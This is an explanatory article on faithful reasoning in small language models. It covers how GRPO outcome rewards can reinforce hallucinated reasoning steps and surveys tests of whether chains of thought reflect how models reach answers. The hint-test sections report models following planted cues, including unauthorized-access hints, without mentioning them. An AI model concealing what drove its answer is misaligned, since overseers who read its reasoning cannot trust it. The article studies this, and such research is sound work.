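# Faithful reasoning in small language models, and rewards that penalise hallucinated steps

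## What are small reasoning models, and what would make their reasoning faithful?

A small reasoning model is a language model with up to about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Such models need little computing power, and the smallest fit on a phone. When they answer a question about a passage, individual reasoning steps often state things that the passage does not support, even when the final answer is right.

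A model's written reasoning is called its chain of thought, and researchers call a chain of thought "faithful" in two different senses. It can accurately reflect the process inside the model that led to the answer, or it can be true to the text the model received. A training method can target one kind of faithfulness without improving the other, so we need to distinguish them before asking how reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) affects either.

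### From very large models to very small ones

Chains of thought began as a technique for very large models. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, and got models to write one by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Eight examples were enough for Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, to set a record on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems. They wrote that the ability emerges in sufficiently large models. The main experiments on hallucinated steps in small models use models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, 300 to 900 times fewer than PaLM.

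The training changed in between. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) took a base model with 671 billion parameters, gave it problems with checkable answers, and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the proper tags. Nothing scored the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

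Many small models learned to reason through distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on the output of a large "teacher". DeepSeek-AI collected 800,000 samples generated with R1 and fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on them, without reinforcement learning. The smallest student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, solved 28.9% of the AIME problems on a single try, against 9.3% for the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the student scored lower than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 33.8% against 49.9%.

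The Qwen team at Alibaba trained its small models differently. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), only the flagship models went through all four stages of training after the base model. The smaller ones, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were trained to match a larger model's probabilities for each next token, which took about a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage training. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that they also inherited the flagships' switch between a thinking mode, in which the model writes a chain of thought before answering, and a non-thinking mode, in which it answers straight away.

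The evidence conflicts on whether a small model can learn to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher. DeepSeek-AI reports that an early attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful gain on AIME problems, and that the model tended to repeat itself as its outputs got longer. But the same paper reports that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained this way reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for its instruction-tuned counterpart. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning beats distillation at every scale from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Differences in data may explain part of the disagreement, since some of the distillation runs in the 2026 paper used only 1,000 questions. The dispute matters less for faithfulness than it might seem, because distillation trains a model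 to imitate its teacher's text, reinforcement learning on answers trains it to get answers right, and neither by itself checks the model's sentences against a source.

Definitions of "small" also vary. *A Short Survey on Small Reasoning Models* (2025) sets the cutoff at 10 billion parameters. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) class models with 7 and 8 billion parameters as large, and train three that they call small: the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B.

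People accept the weaknesses of small models because they need less memory, energy and computing time. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 1.7 billion parameters takes up about 3.4 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. DeepSeek-R1 would need about 1.3 terabytes at the same precision. Nie and colleagues are interested in phones and other edge devices, and DeepSeek-AI gives energy use as a reason for releasing its distilled models. Researchers can also retrain a small model many times. An ordinary reinforcement-learning run on Qwen3-1.7B took Nie and colleagues 35.59 GPU hours.

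### A passage, a question and a bad step

In open-book question answering, the model gets a question and a passage that contains the evidence for the answer. Many practical systems work this way, with a search tool finding a document and the model answering from it. The passage also makes reasoning easier to check, because a checker only has to decide whether the passage supports each step, rather than whether the step is true of the world. This still requires a judgment about meaning, which is harder to automate than checking a sum.

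A miniature case, invented for the purpose, shows what can go wrong. The passage reads: "The Elm Bridge opened in 1904. The Oak Bridge opened in 1911 and was rebuilt in 1950." The question is which bridge opened first. The model writes:

1. The Elm Bridge opened in 1904.
2. The Oak Bridge opened in 1950.
3. So the Elm Bridge opened first.

It then answers "the Elm Bridge", which is correct. Step 2 is a hallucinated step because it gives the year of the rebuilding as the year of the opening, which contradicts the passage. A grader who checked only the answer would still give full marks.

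### Faithful to what?

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark from June 2026, distinguishes the two meanings as process faithfulness and context faithfulness. Its definition of context faithfulness is exact enough to apply by hand. A step is context-faithful if every claim it introduces is either directly supported by the supplied text or follows from it by valid deduction. A step is context-unfaithful if it contradicts the text, makes something up or adds an unsupported claim.

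Step 1 of the bridge example passes, and step 2 fails. Step 3 passes if a judge considers it alone, because the passage entails that the Elm Bridge opened first (1904 comes before 1911). But the chain reached that conclusion from a false date, so a judge who requires every conclusion to rest on sound premises would fail it. Sentences like "let me reread the passage" make no claim, so they pass by default. Every figure for how often small models hallucinate depends on judgments like these.

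Papers also differ on how much a step must do to count as faithful. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as faithful only if the facts it uses belong to the required evidence, the smallest set of facts needed to answer the question. Suppose step 2 had read "The Oak Bridge was rebuilt in 1950." The step is context-faithful by the GRACE definition because the passage contains this fact, but it is not faithful by the *FaithRL* definition because the rebuilding is irrelevant to which bridge opened first. This stricter rule targets chains that list true but irrelevant statements and never form an argument.

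Process faithfulness depends on whether the stated reasoning accurately explains how the model reached its answer, a question Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A reader cannot judge this by checking the chain against the passage. Testing it requires changing the chain or the prompt and seeing what happens to the answer. One such test, described in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026), is to take the factors that the chain presents as decisive, change them in the prompt, and check that the answer changes as the chain implies. In the bridge example, the chain presents the opening years as decisive. If they are swapped in the passage, so that Elm opened in 1911 and Oak in 1904, the model should answer "Oak". If it still answers "Elm", the chain did not describe what drove the answer.

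Most such tests assess a whole response or a model, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out, so assessing a single step requires a finer measure. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) examines how much each step and the final answer depend on the steps before them. It expresses this dependence as conditional mutual information, which is roughly how much an earlier step narrows down what comes later once everything else is known. It treats evidence grounding, meaning whether a source supports a step, separately.

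A step can have either property without the other. Suppose first that the model did misread the passage. It internally represented the Oak Bridge's opening year as 1950, compared 1904 with 1950, and answered "Elm". Step 2 then accurately describes what the model computed but misstates the passage, so it is process-faithful and context-unfaithful.

Suppose step 2 had said 1911, so that every sentence agreed with the passage, but the model had picked Elm because the passage mentions it first. The whole chain would be context-faithful, but none of its sentences would have affected the answer. This is plausible because a Qwen3 model can answer with its thinking mode switched off, and it may not need the chain for a question this easy.

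Neither property is the same as factual truth. Suppose the passage's date of 1911 is a misprint and the Oak Bridge really opened in 1909. A step that gives 1909, perhaps because the model learned the date in training, is true but context-unfaithful, while a step that gives 1911 is false but context-faithful. Nie and colleagues make the same distinction between factual hallucinations, which depart from real-world facts, and faithfulness hallucinations, which in open-book question answering depart from the supplied text.

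Faithful reasoning is also different from a correct answer. In the bridge example, the answer is right but one step is bad. A model can also copy both opening years correctly and then name the wrong bridge. In the output of real models, Pham and colleagues found right answers that followed unfaithful steps and wrong answers that followed fully faithful chains.

Titles in the field are therefore easy to misread. In February 2026 two groups, Nie and colleagues and Gui and colleagues, separately published training methods called FaithRL. Both methods reward steps that the source text supports, and neither aims to make the chain match the model's internal process. Most safety research on "chain-of-thought faithfulness" is about that match, because developers hope to monitor models by reading their reasoning, which works poorly if the chain leaves out the real cause of an answer. The studies that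 *Legibility is Not Interpretability* surveys under this heading all use "faithfulness" in the process sense. In a typical study, the experimenters put a hint in the prompt, and the model follows the hint without mentioning it. A context-faithfulness check would help little there, because a chain can omit the hint without contradicting the prompt.

### What an outcome reward does to the bridge example

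Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase a numerical reward. The simplest choice is an outcome reward, which scores a rollout (one complete sampled output, including the chain of thought and the answer) by its final answer alone. This takes little compute, since a short program can compare the answer with the key. DeepSeek-AI chose outcome rewards over rewards from a trained neural network because it found that a model learns to exploit the network's mistakes during large-scale training.

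The usual algorithm for training on such rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 flagships used it, and both FaithRL methods build on it. GRPO adapts an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which trains a second network to predict the reward. That network is usually about as big as the model itself. GRPO instead samples several rollouts for the same question and uses their average reward as the estimate.

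For each question, the model first writes a group of rollouts. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 per question and Nie and colleagues 8. Each rollout *i* then gets a reward *r*ᵢ, and from these the algorithm computes an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage.

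Suppose the model answers the bridge question four times, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

| Rollout | Chain of thought | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Elm opened in 1904. Oak opened in 1950. So Elm opened first. | Elm | 1 | +1 |
| B | Elm opened in 1904. Oak opened in 1911. So Elm opened first. | Elm | 1 | +1 |
| C | Oak opened in 1904. Elm opened in 1911. So Oak opened first. | Oak | 0 | −1 |
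| D | Elm opened in 1904. Oak opened in 1911. So Oak opened first. | Oak | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5, so each rollout's reward lies 0.5 above or below it. The squared differences are all 0.25, so their average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.5. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives +1 for A and B, and −1 for C and D. This follows the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of squares by the group size. Software that divides by one less than the group size would give ±0.87 instead of ±1. Nie and colleagues score a wrong answer as −1 instead of 0, but the results here would be the same, because subtracting the mean cancels any shift in the rewards and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any scaling.

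Then comes the update. For each token the algorithm takes the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one, and adjusts the model to increase

min( ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A* )

where "clip" holds the ratio inside a band of width ε on either side of 1. Say that ε is 0.2, and that the token "1950" in rollout A had probability 0.30 when the model wrote it. Its advantage is +1, so the objective improves as the probability climbs to 0.36 and is flat after that. For a token with the same starting probability and an advantage of −1, the downward push stops at 0.24. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

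So the hallucinated step in rollout A gets the same +1 as the sound steps around it. In this group, the hallucinated date is even reinforced more than the correct one. Rollouts A, B and D all begin with the same sentence about the Elm Bridge and then give a year for the Oak Bridge. The correct year, "1911", appears once in a winning rollout and once in a losing one of the same length, so the two effects on its probability cancel at the first update. The hallucinated year, "1950", appears only in a winning rollout, so its probability rises. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, the probability of "1911" falls.

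Another draw of four rollouts could favour the other year. Over many draws, which year the reward favours depends on how often each one leads to a right answer. Here they do equally well, because 1911 and 1950 both come after 1904, so a model that compares the years correctly will answer "Elm" with either. The outcome reward therefore does not train the model to prefer the year in the passage.

Rollout D shows the opposite problem. Its first two sentences are sound and the mistake is in the last, but all three get −1. Gui and colleagues object that outcome rewards reinforce bad steps when the final answer is right and punish good partial work when it is wrong.

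Dividing by the standard deviation can give a lucky hallucination more weight. If a share *p* of the group answers correctly, the formula gives each correct rollout an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*). This is 1 when half the group is correct, as above, and about 2.65 when only one rollout out of eight is. On a hard question that a small model nearly always gets wrong, a single rollout that reaches the right answer through a bad step is therefore reinforced much more strongly than it would be on an easy question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the division gives extra weight to questions that a model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and describes a proposal to drop it. Dropping the division would weaken the signal from rare successes on hard questions, and some of those successes come from sound reasoning.

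Outcome rewards also overlook flawed reasoning on logic puzzles, where a theorem prover can check each step against the stated premises. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tests a 7-billion-parameter model on such puzzles. In one example, the model correctly judges a statement about a character named Hattie to be false, but the prover rejects its reasoning. An outcome reward gives this response the full 1.0, while the paper's own scheme gives 0.3 to a right answer with any unverified step.

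Even a reward of 0.3 is not necessarily a penalty. GRPO compares rollouts only with others in their group, so whether partial credit counts as good or bad depends on the other rewards in that group. A worked example in another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has four rollouts with rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the one with half credit gets an advantage of −0.30. If a rollout with a bad step earns 0.3 and every other rollout in its group scores zero, its advantage is positive, and that advantage applies to the bad step too.

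## Does a small model's written reasoning match how it reached its answer?

How well a small model's written reasoning matches how it reached its answer depends heavily on the task. When one sentence of the reasoning is deleted, small models often change their answer on grade-school arithmetic but rarely do when judging whether a review is positive or negative. This is evidence only about process faithfulness, because deleting a sentence doesn't show whether a source supports it.

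Researchers test process faithfulness in two main ways. In an intervention test, they edit the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. In a hint test, they plant a cue in the prompt and, if the model follows it, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges this.

### Editing the chain

Lanham and colleagues designed four interventions in 2023 and ran them on a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Take a sound chain for the bridge question: Elm opened in 1904, Oak opened in 1911, so Elm opened first. The interventions would work like this:

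- Cut the chain after each sentence in turn and ask for the answer at once. If the model says "Elm" even with an empty chain, the sentences did not decide the answer.
- Have another model put a mistake into one sentence, such as "Elm opened in 1914", and let the first model continue from there. If it still says "Elm", it may be ignoring what it wrote.
- Replace the whole chain with dots. If accuracy holds up, the benefit of a chain comes from the extra computation and not from the words.
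- Have another model, which cannot see the question, reword the start of the chain. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss.

Results on the first two tests varied widely by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The dots did not improve accuracy, and reworded chains worked about as well as the originals, so where the chain helped, the benefit seems to have come from its content. On LogiQA, a logic test, the chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the model relied on it more than it did on any other task except AQuA.

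A chain can pass these tests and still be unfaithful, because it can affect the answer while misdescribing how the model reached it. Lanham and colleagues say that each test rules out only one way of being unfaithful.

### What happens as models get smaller

Lanham and colleagues also compared how much models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters rely on their written reasoning. They used a measure that needs less compute, which was how often a model's answer changes when it writes a chain of reasoning first. The 13-billion model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion one on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than every smaller model on six. Writing a chain improved the accuracy of models below 13 billion little or not at all, and the researchers suspected that these models were not yet capable enough to use one.

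Later papers tend to describe this hump as a steady trend. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) reports that larger models were generally more faithful. Lanham and colleagues write in their own introduction that smaller models are often more faithful than larger ones. That is true of their 13-billion-parameter model compared with the 175-billion one, but applying it to a 1-billion-parameter model would contradict most of their results. On their addition problems, reliance on the written reasoning did fall steadily with size, but they had to leave out the two smallest models, which did not consistently answer with a number.

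The low scores of the smallest models may also be an artefact. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the comparison on open models, including the Pythia DPO family, which runs from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found a similar curve in that family, peaking at about 1 billion. But a weak model often prefers one letter whatever the question, so it picks that letter with or without a chain. To correct for this, they divided the share of answers that stayed the same with and without a chain by the share of questions on which the model picked the same letter after they shuffled the choices.

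Suppose a weak model repeats its letter 90% of the time in both comparisons, so its score is 0.9/0.9, or 1. A strong model might repeat its letter 80% of the time when it adds a chain but only 30% of the time after a shuffle, because it picks the right answer's new letter. Its score is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. A higher score means less reliance on the chain, so the weak model no longer looks especially unfaithful.

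Accuracy accounts for 74% of the variation in the corrected score, compared with 2.5% before the correction, and Bentham and colleagues doubt that the corrected score is a valid measure of faithfulness. The invented numbers illustrate one reason for the link. A model that gets questions right follows the correct answer when it moves, and this alone raises the score. Neither version of the measure can establish whether small models reason faithfully.

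### Small reasoning models under intervention

Those experiments did not use models trained to reason at length. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested newer models by deleting one sentence of the reasoning at a time. They call the share of deletions that change the answer "necessity", and the share of sentences that produce the same answer on their own "sufficiency". Six small open models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, averaged 55% necessity and 14% sufficiency on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On sentiment, they averaged 8% necessity and 76% sufficiency. The samples were small, at 100 questions per model, and the six-model average does not show whether a model with 0.8 billion parameters differs from one with 8 billion.

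Some much larger models had far lower necessity scores on the same math problems: 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A strong model can often work out a missing line of grade-school arithmetic from the lines around it, so these low scores do not necessarily mean that the larger models reason less honestly.

Low necessity can mean that the model ignored its chain, or that the chain contains several independent routes to the answer. Basu and Chakraborty reject the second explanation because GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on sentiment would imply at least 1,000 routes, which they consider absurd. That doesn't follow. By their own bound, necessity is at most one divided by the number of routes, so a necessity of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 routes but doesn't require that many. Two would be enough, because if a sentence is deleted from one route, the other still gives the answer, and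 necessity is zero. High necessity is more informative, so the 55% on math is fairly good evidence that small models use what they write there.

Their evidence from the models' attention is weaker. They compared how much attention models give to a real chain and to the same chain in shuffled order. On GSM8K the difference was zero for Qwen3-0.6B and 7 percentage points for Qwen3-8B. They conclude that the smaller model responds to the chain's position and not its content, even though deletions changed its answers 55% of the time. But a shuffled chain contains the same numbers, so a model that looks up the numbers it needs could give both versions the same attention.

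They also report that, on 15 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student settles on its next token by layer 7 of 28. They interpret this as the model committing to an answer early. But if they measured this at the end of the reasoning chain, as they did for attention, the model could have been copying an answer it had already written.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran a much larger experiment on nine reasoning models, four of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They used only problems that every model had solved, including 600 from mathematics competitions. At five points in each chain they made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and then sampled eight continuations. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight reached the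 right answer.

Most models nearly always recovered. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student recovered least in every case, and it often had to write much more to do so. The table gives the average change in chain length, excluding the inserted text.

| Inserted text | DeepSeek student, Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek student, Qwen 7B | DeepSeek student, Llama 8B | Llama-Nemotron 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
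| A wrong reasoning step | +32% | +9% | +20% | +18% |
| A false mathematical fact | +66% | +15% | +21% | +21% |
| The start of an unrelated chain | +146% | +21% | +32% | +74% |
| Random characters | +111% | +34% | +18% | +78% |
| A paragraph from Wikipedia | +665% | +124% | +57% | +158% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model's damaged chains were usually still good enough to finish from. It was robust on 65.3% of problems when it continued them itself, compared with 97.1% when the 32-billion-parameter QwQ continued the same chains.

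Recovery is hard to interpret as evidence about faithfulness. In one example, a 14-billion-parameter model's chain contained a false fact, and the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. The chain therefore shows why the false fact did not affect the answer. Another model might ignore the fact without comment and still answer correctly, in which case its chain would not explain the answer. Lanham's mistake test scores both cases the same because the answer is unchanged in both. It would therefore tend to rate the 1.5-billion-parameter student as the most faithful of the nine models because that student is the worst at repairing errors.

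Rewording has a similar problem. In the 2026 experiment, it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. von Recum and colleagues found that this was because the rewriting had removed expressions of doubt like "let me check", and the models continued in the same confident style and checked themselves less. This explains the drop without the hidden code in the original wording that Lanham's logic might suggest.

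### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they built biases into the examples in a prompt, such as a pattern in the position of the answers. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their explanations did not mention it.

In 2025 Anthropic applied the idea to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, neither of which is small. Its researchers added hints to the questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor had indicated a certain answer, or what looked like metadata containing the answer. When the hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For a group of more troubling hints, including one that said the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. The chains that left out the hint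 were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Anthropic notes that the questions were easy enough to answer without a chain, and that a model's real reasoning might be harder to hide on tasks that need one.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans reported that reasoning models mention such cues much more often than ordinary models do. They tentatively attributed the difference to rule-based rewards.

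In 2026, Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the case as influenced and had a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decide whether the chain acknowledged the hint. The chains did so in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

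OLMo-3-7B-Think, from the research institute AI2, is the only small reasoning model among the 12. It acknowledged the hint in 56.9% of the cases where the hint influenced its answer, ranking tenth. Across the whole group, size accounted for only about 7% of the variation in a simple fit. But the fit measured size by the number of parameters active for each token, and no model had fewer than 7 billion parameters in total. None of the hint tests by Anthropic, Young, or Zaman and Srivastava (whose study is discussed below) includes a reasoning model under 7 billion parameters, and none provides a figure for the 0.6-to-1.7-billion-parameter models at the centre of the work on hallucinated steps.

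In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) tested whether models that mention the hint in their chain also mention it in the answer that the user sees. Young searched both texts for keywords and found them in the chain but not in the answer in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. The figure was 58.9% for OLMo-3-7B-Think and 88.3% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The method is crude, though, because the keywords include everyday words like "source" and "consistent", which can turn up in reasoning unrelated to the hint.

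### Without a planted hint

Hints in prompts are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions by asking each one in both directions. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 tries, citing the hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 tries. In one of those chains, it dropped the hemispheres and argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

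The researchers tested 15 frontier models on 4,834 such pairs. They flagged a pair if accuracy on its two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. The share of pairs flagged ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Earlier versions of the paper reported 3.2% to 19.6%, before the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions.

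DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.37% here, although it did not mention 61% of the hints it followed in Anthropic's test. The two numbers measure different things because Anthropic counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs and set a high bar for flagging one. Their method also leaves some doubt about what causes a flagged pair, since a reworded question might lead a model to recall different facts. But in 18% of a typical model's flagged pairs, the argument changed without any change in the facts recalled, so different recall cannot explain those pairs.

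There is little evidence of this kind on small models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on, changing the prompt without planting hints to see what affected the model's behaviour. It describes some reasoning chains that give a false reason for a choice, and others that contain nothing false but leave out so much that a reader could not predict what the model does.

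### Does silence about a hint prove unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. A chain compresses a computation spread over a whole network into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. A hint could also shape the written steps without being named in them. Suppose someone adds to the bridge question that a professor believes the Oak Bridge opened first. The model then writes that Elm opened in 1911 and Oak in 1904, and answers "Oak". The chain never mentions the professor, but the swapped dates may be what produced the answer.

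They tested this on three small models with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. These are ordinary instruction-tuned models, not reasoning models. By the standard hint test, at least 80% of the chains were unfaithful for every model, task and type of hint. The researchers then measured how a hint reaches the answer. Let *x* be the plain prompt and *c* the chain it produces, let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the prompt and chain with the hint, and let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions:

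direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

To measure the direct effect, the researchers show the model the hint but keep the chain it wrote without the hint. For the indirect effect, they remove the hint but keep the chain the model wrote under its influence. If the probability of the hinted answer rises from 0.10 to 0.30 with the hint alone, and from 0.10 to 0.45 with the influenced chain alone, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35.

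With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three tasks, even though the chains did not name the hint. So these chains influenced the answer and were not just added after the model had chosen it. Qwen3-32B, the only reasoning model in the study, gave mixed results. With the metadata hint, its indirect effect was negative, meaning that the chain made the hinted answer less likely.

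Zaman and Srivastava's second argument is less convincing. They sampled many chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint. For Gemma with the professor hint, this reached nearly 90% at *k* = 16, which they take to mean that single chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentions the hint in only 10% of its chains would reach 81% at *k* = 16 by chance alone (1 − 0.9¹⁶), and a user normally reads one chain. They reply that chance would make the curves rise similarly for every type of hint, yet the curves for metadata and visual markers stayed nearly flat. But a curve would also look flat if the rate per chain were very low. At 0.1% per chain, it would reach only 1.6% after 16 chains.

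The judge that decided whether a chain mentioned the hint was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it detected only 31% of all real mentions. The researchers repeated two of their other tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

They are right that a hint test measures whether a chain discloses the hint, and that a chain that doesn't mention it can still have produced the answer. That is little help to someone who reads chains to find out *why* a model answered as it did. In the bridge example, the swapped dates do lead to "Oak", but the reader never learns that they were swapped because of the professor.

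### Why the tests disagree about the same model

Two reasonable tests gave very different results for DeepSeek-V3.2. On 100 GSM8K problems, Mehta found that adding a chain of thought changed the model's answer 44% of the time. When Basu and Chakraborty deleted single sentences from its chains on the same benchmark, the answer changed 3.6% of the time. Both results can be right, because the model may need a chain to solve these problems without needing any particular sentence of it.

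In Zaman and Srivastava's study, the ranking of small models depended on how faithfulness was tested. One test checked whether a model uses the reasoning it wrote. It replaced the chain of thought with three dots and counted the chain as faithful if the answer changed. Another checked whether the knowledge in the chain is also behind the model's direct answer. It trained the model to forget a single step and counted the chain as faithful if the model's answer *without* a chain then changed. Gemma did better on the first test, while Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B generally did better on the second. The second test only applies when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain, and most of those cases fail the first test.

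Even within a single hint test, which model ranks as more faithful can depend on the scoring method. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the chains, OLMo-3-7B-Think acknowledged 56.9% of the hints it followed, and the 32-billion-parameter version acknowledged 81.0%. Young also scored the same chains by searching for telltale phrases and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. This method gave 80.2% for the small model and 71.9% for the large one. The phrase search accepts any mention of the hint, while Sonnet judged whether the chain depended on it. A small model's chain could pass the first check and fail the second if it mentions the professor's opinion but then claims that the model worked out the answer independently.

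## How common are hallucinated steps in small models?

Most chains of thought from small reasoning models contain at least one hallucinated step. When Nie and colleagues tested two of these models on questions about news articles, the models hallucinated in 8% to 41% of their sentences, depending on the model and on whether the final answer was right. These figures concern context faithfulness before any training to improve it.

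### How often the answers are unsupported

Nie and colleagues gave each model questions and passages from five datasets (SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA) and instructed it to answer only from the passage. They scored the answers in two ways.

The first score, F1, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer). If the reference is "Elm Bridge" and the model answers "Elm Bridge in 1904", precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. For the second score, the answer faithful rate, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, gets the passage, the question and the answer but not the reference, and judges whether the passage supports the answer.

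The table gives averages over the five datasets, with both scores out of 100.

| Model | Answer faithful rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek student, 1.5B | 66.20 | 44.87 |
| DeepSeek student, 7B | 86.20 | 59.69 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.32 | 60.21 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.12 | 69.25 |

The smaller DeepSeek student scores 20.0 points lower on faithfulness and 14.8 points lower on F1 than the 7-billion-parameter student. The Qwen3 models also improve with size, and Qwen3-8B reaches an F1 of 72.93. But size is not the only factor. Qwen3-0.6B has less than half the parameters of the smaller DeepSeek student, yet its answers are faithful far more often, and its F1 is slightly higher than that of the 7-billion-parameter student.

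Faithfulness and F1 can also diverge. Qwen3-1.7B's answers are faithful more often on NewsQA (92.0%) than on TriviaQA (85.4%), but its F1 is much lower on NewsQA (53.5, compared with 78.5). An answer that is fully supported by a news article can still have a low F1 if, for instance, it is worded differently from the reference answer or gives more detail.

### Inside the reasoning

Nie and colleagues then examined the chains of thought that two of the models wrote on NewsQA. Qwen3-32B compared each sentence with the article and labelled it "yes" (supported), "no" (unsupported or wrong) or "neutral" (a remark that makes no factual claim, such as "Wait, I need to think"). The researchers counted a chain as faithful only if it contained no hallucinated sentence.

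| Model | Faithful answers | Chains with no hallucinated sentence | Key paths with no hallucinated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek student, 1.5B | 67.40% | 6.00% | 39.11% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.00% | 28.35% | 52.93% |

The last column is there because many sentences in a chain have little to do with the answer. To find the ones that matter, Nie and colleagues remove sentences one at a time and measure how much the perplexity of the remaining text rises. Perplexity is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. An answer has a perplexity of 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of 0.1.

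This example uses invented numbers to show how the search might go on the flawed bridge chain from earlier. Step 1 has the correct year for the Elm Bridge, step 2 has the wrong year (1950) for the Oak Bridge, and step 3 is the conclusion that Elm opened first.

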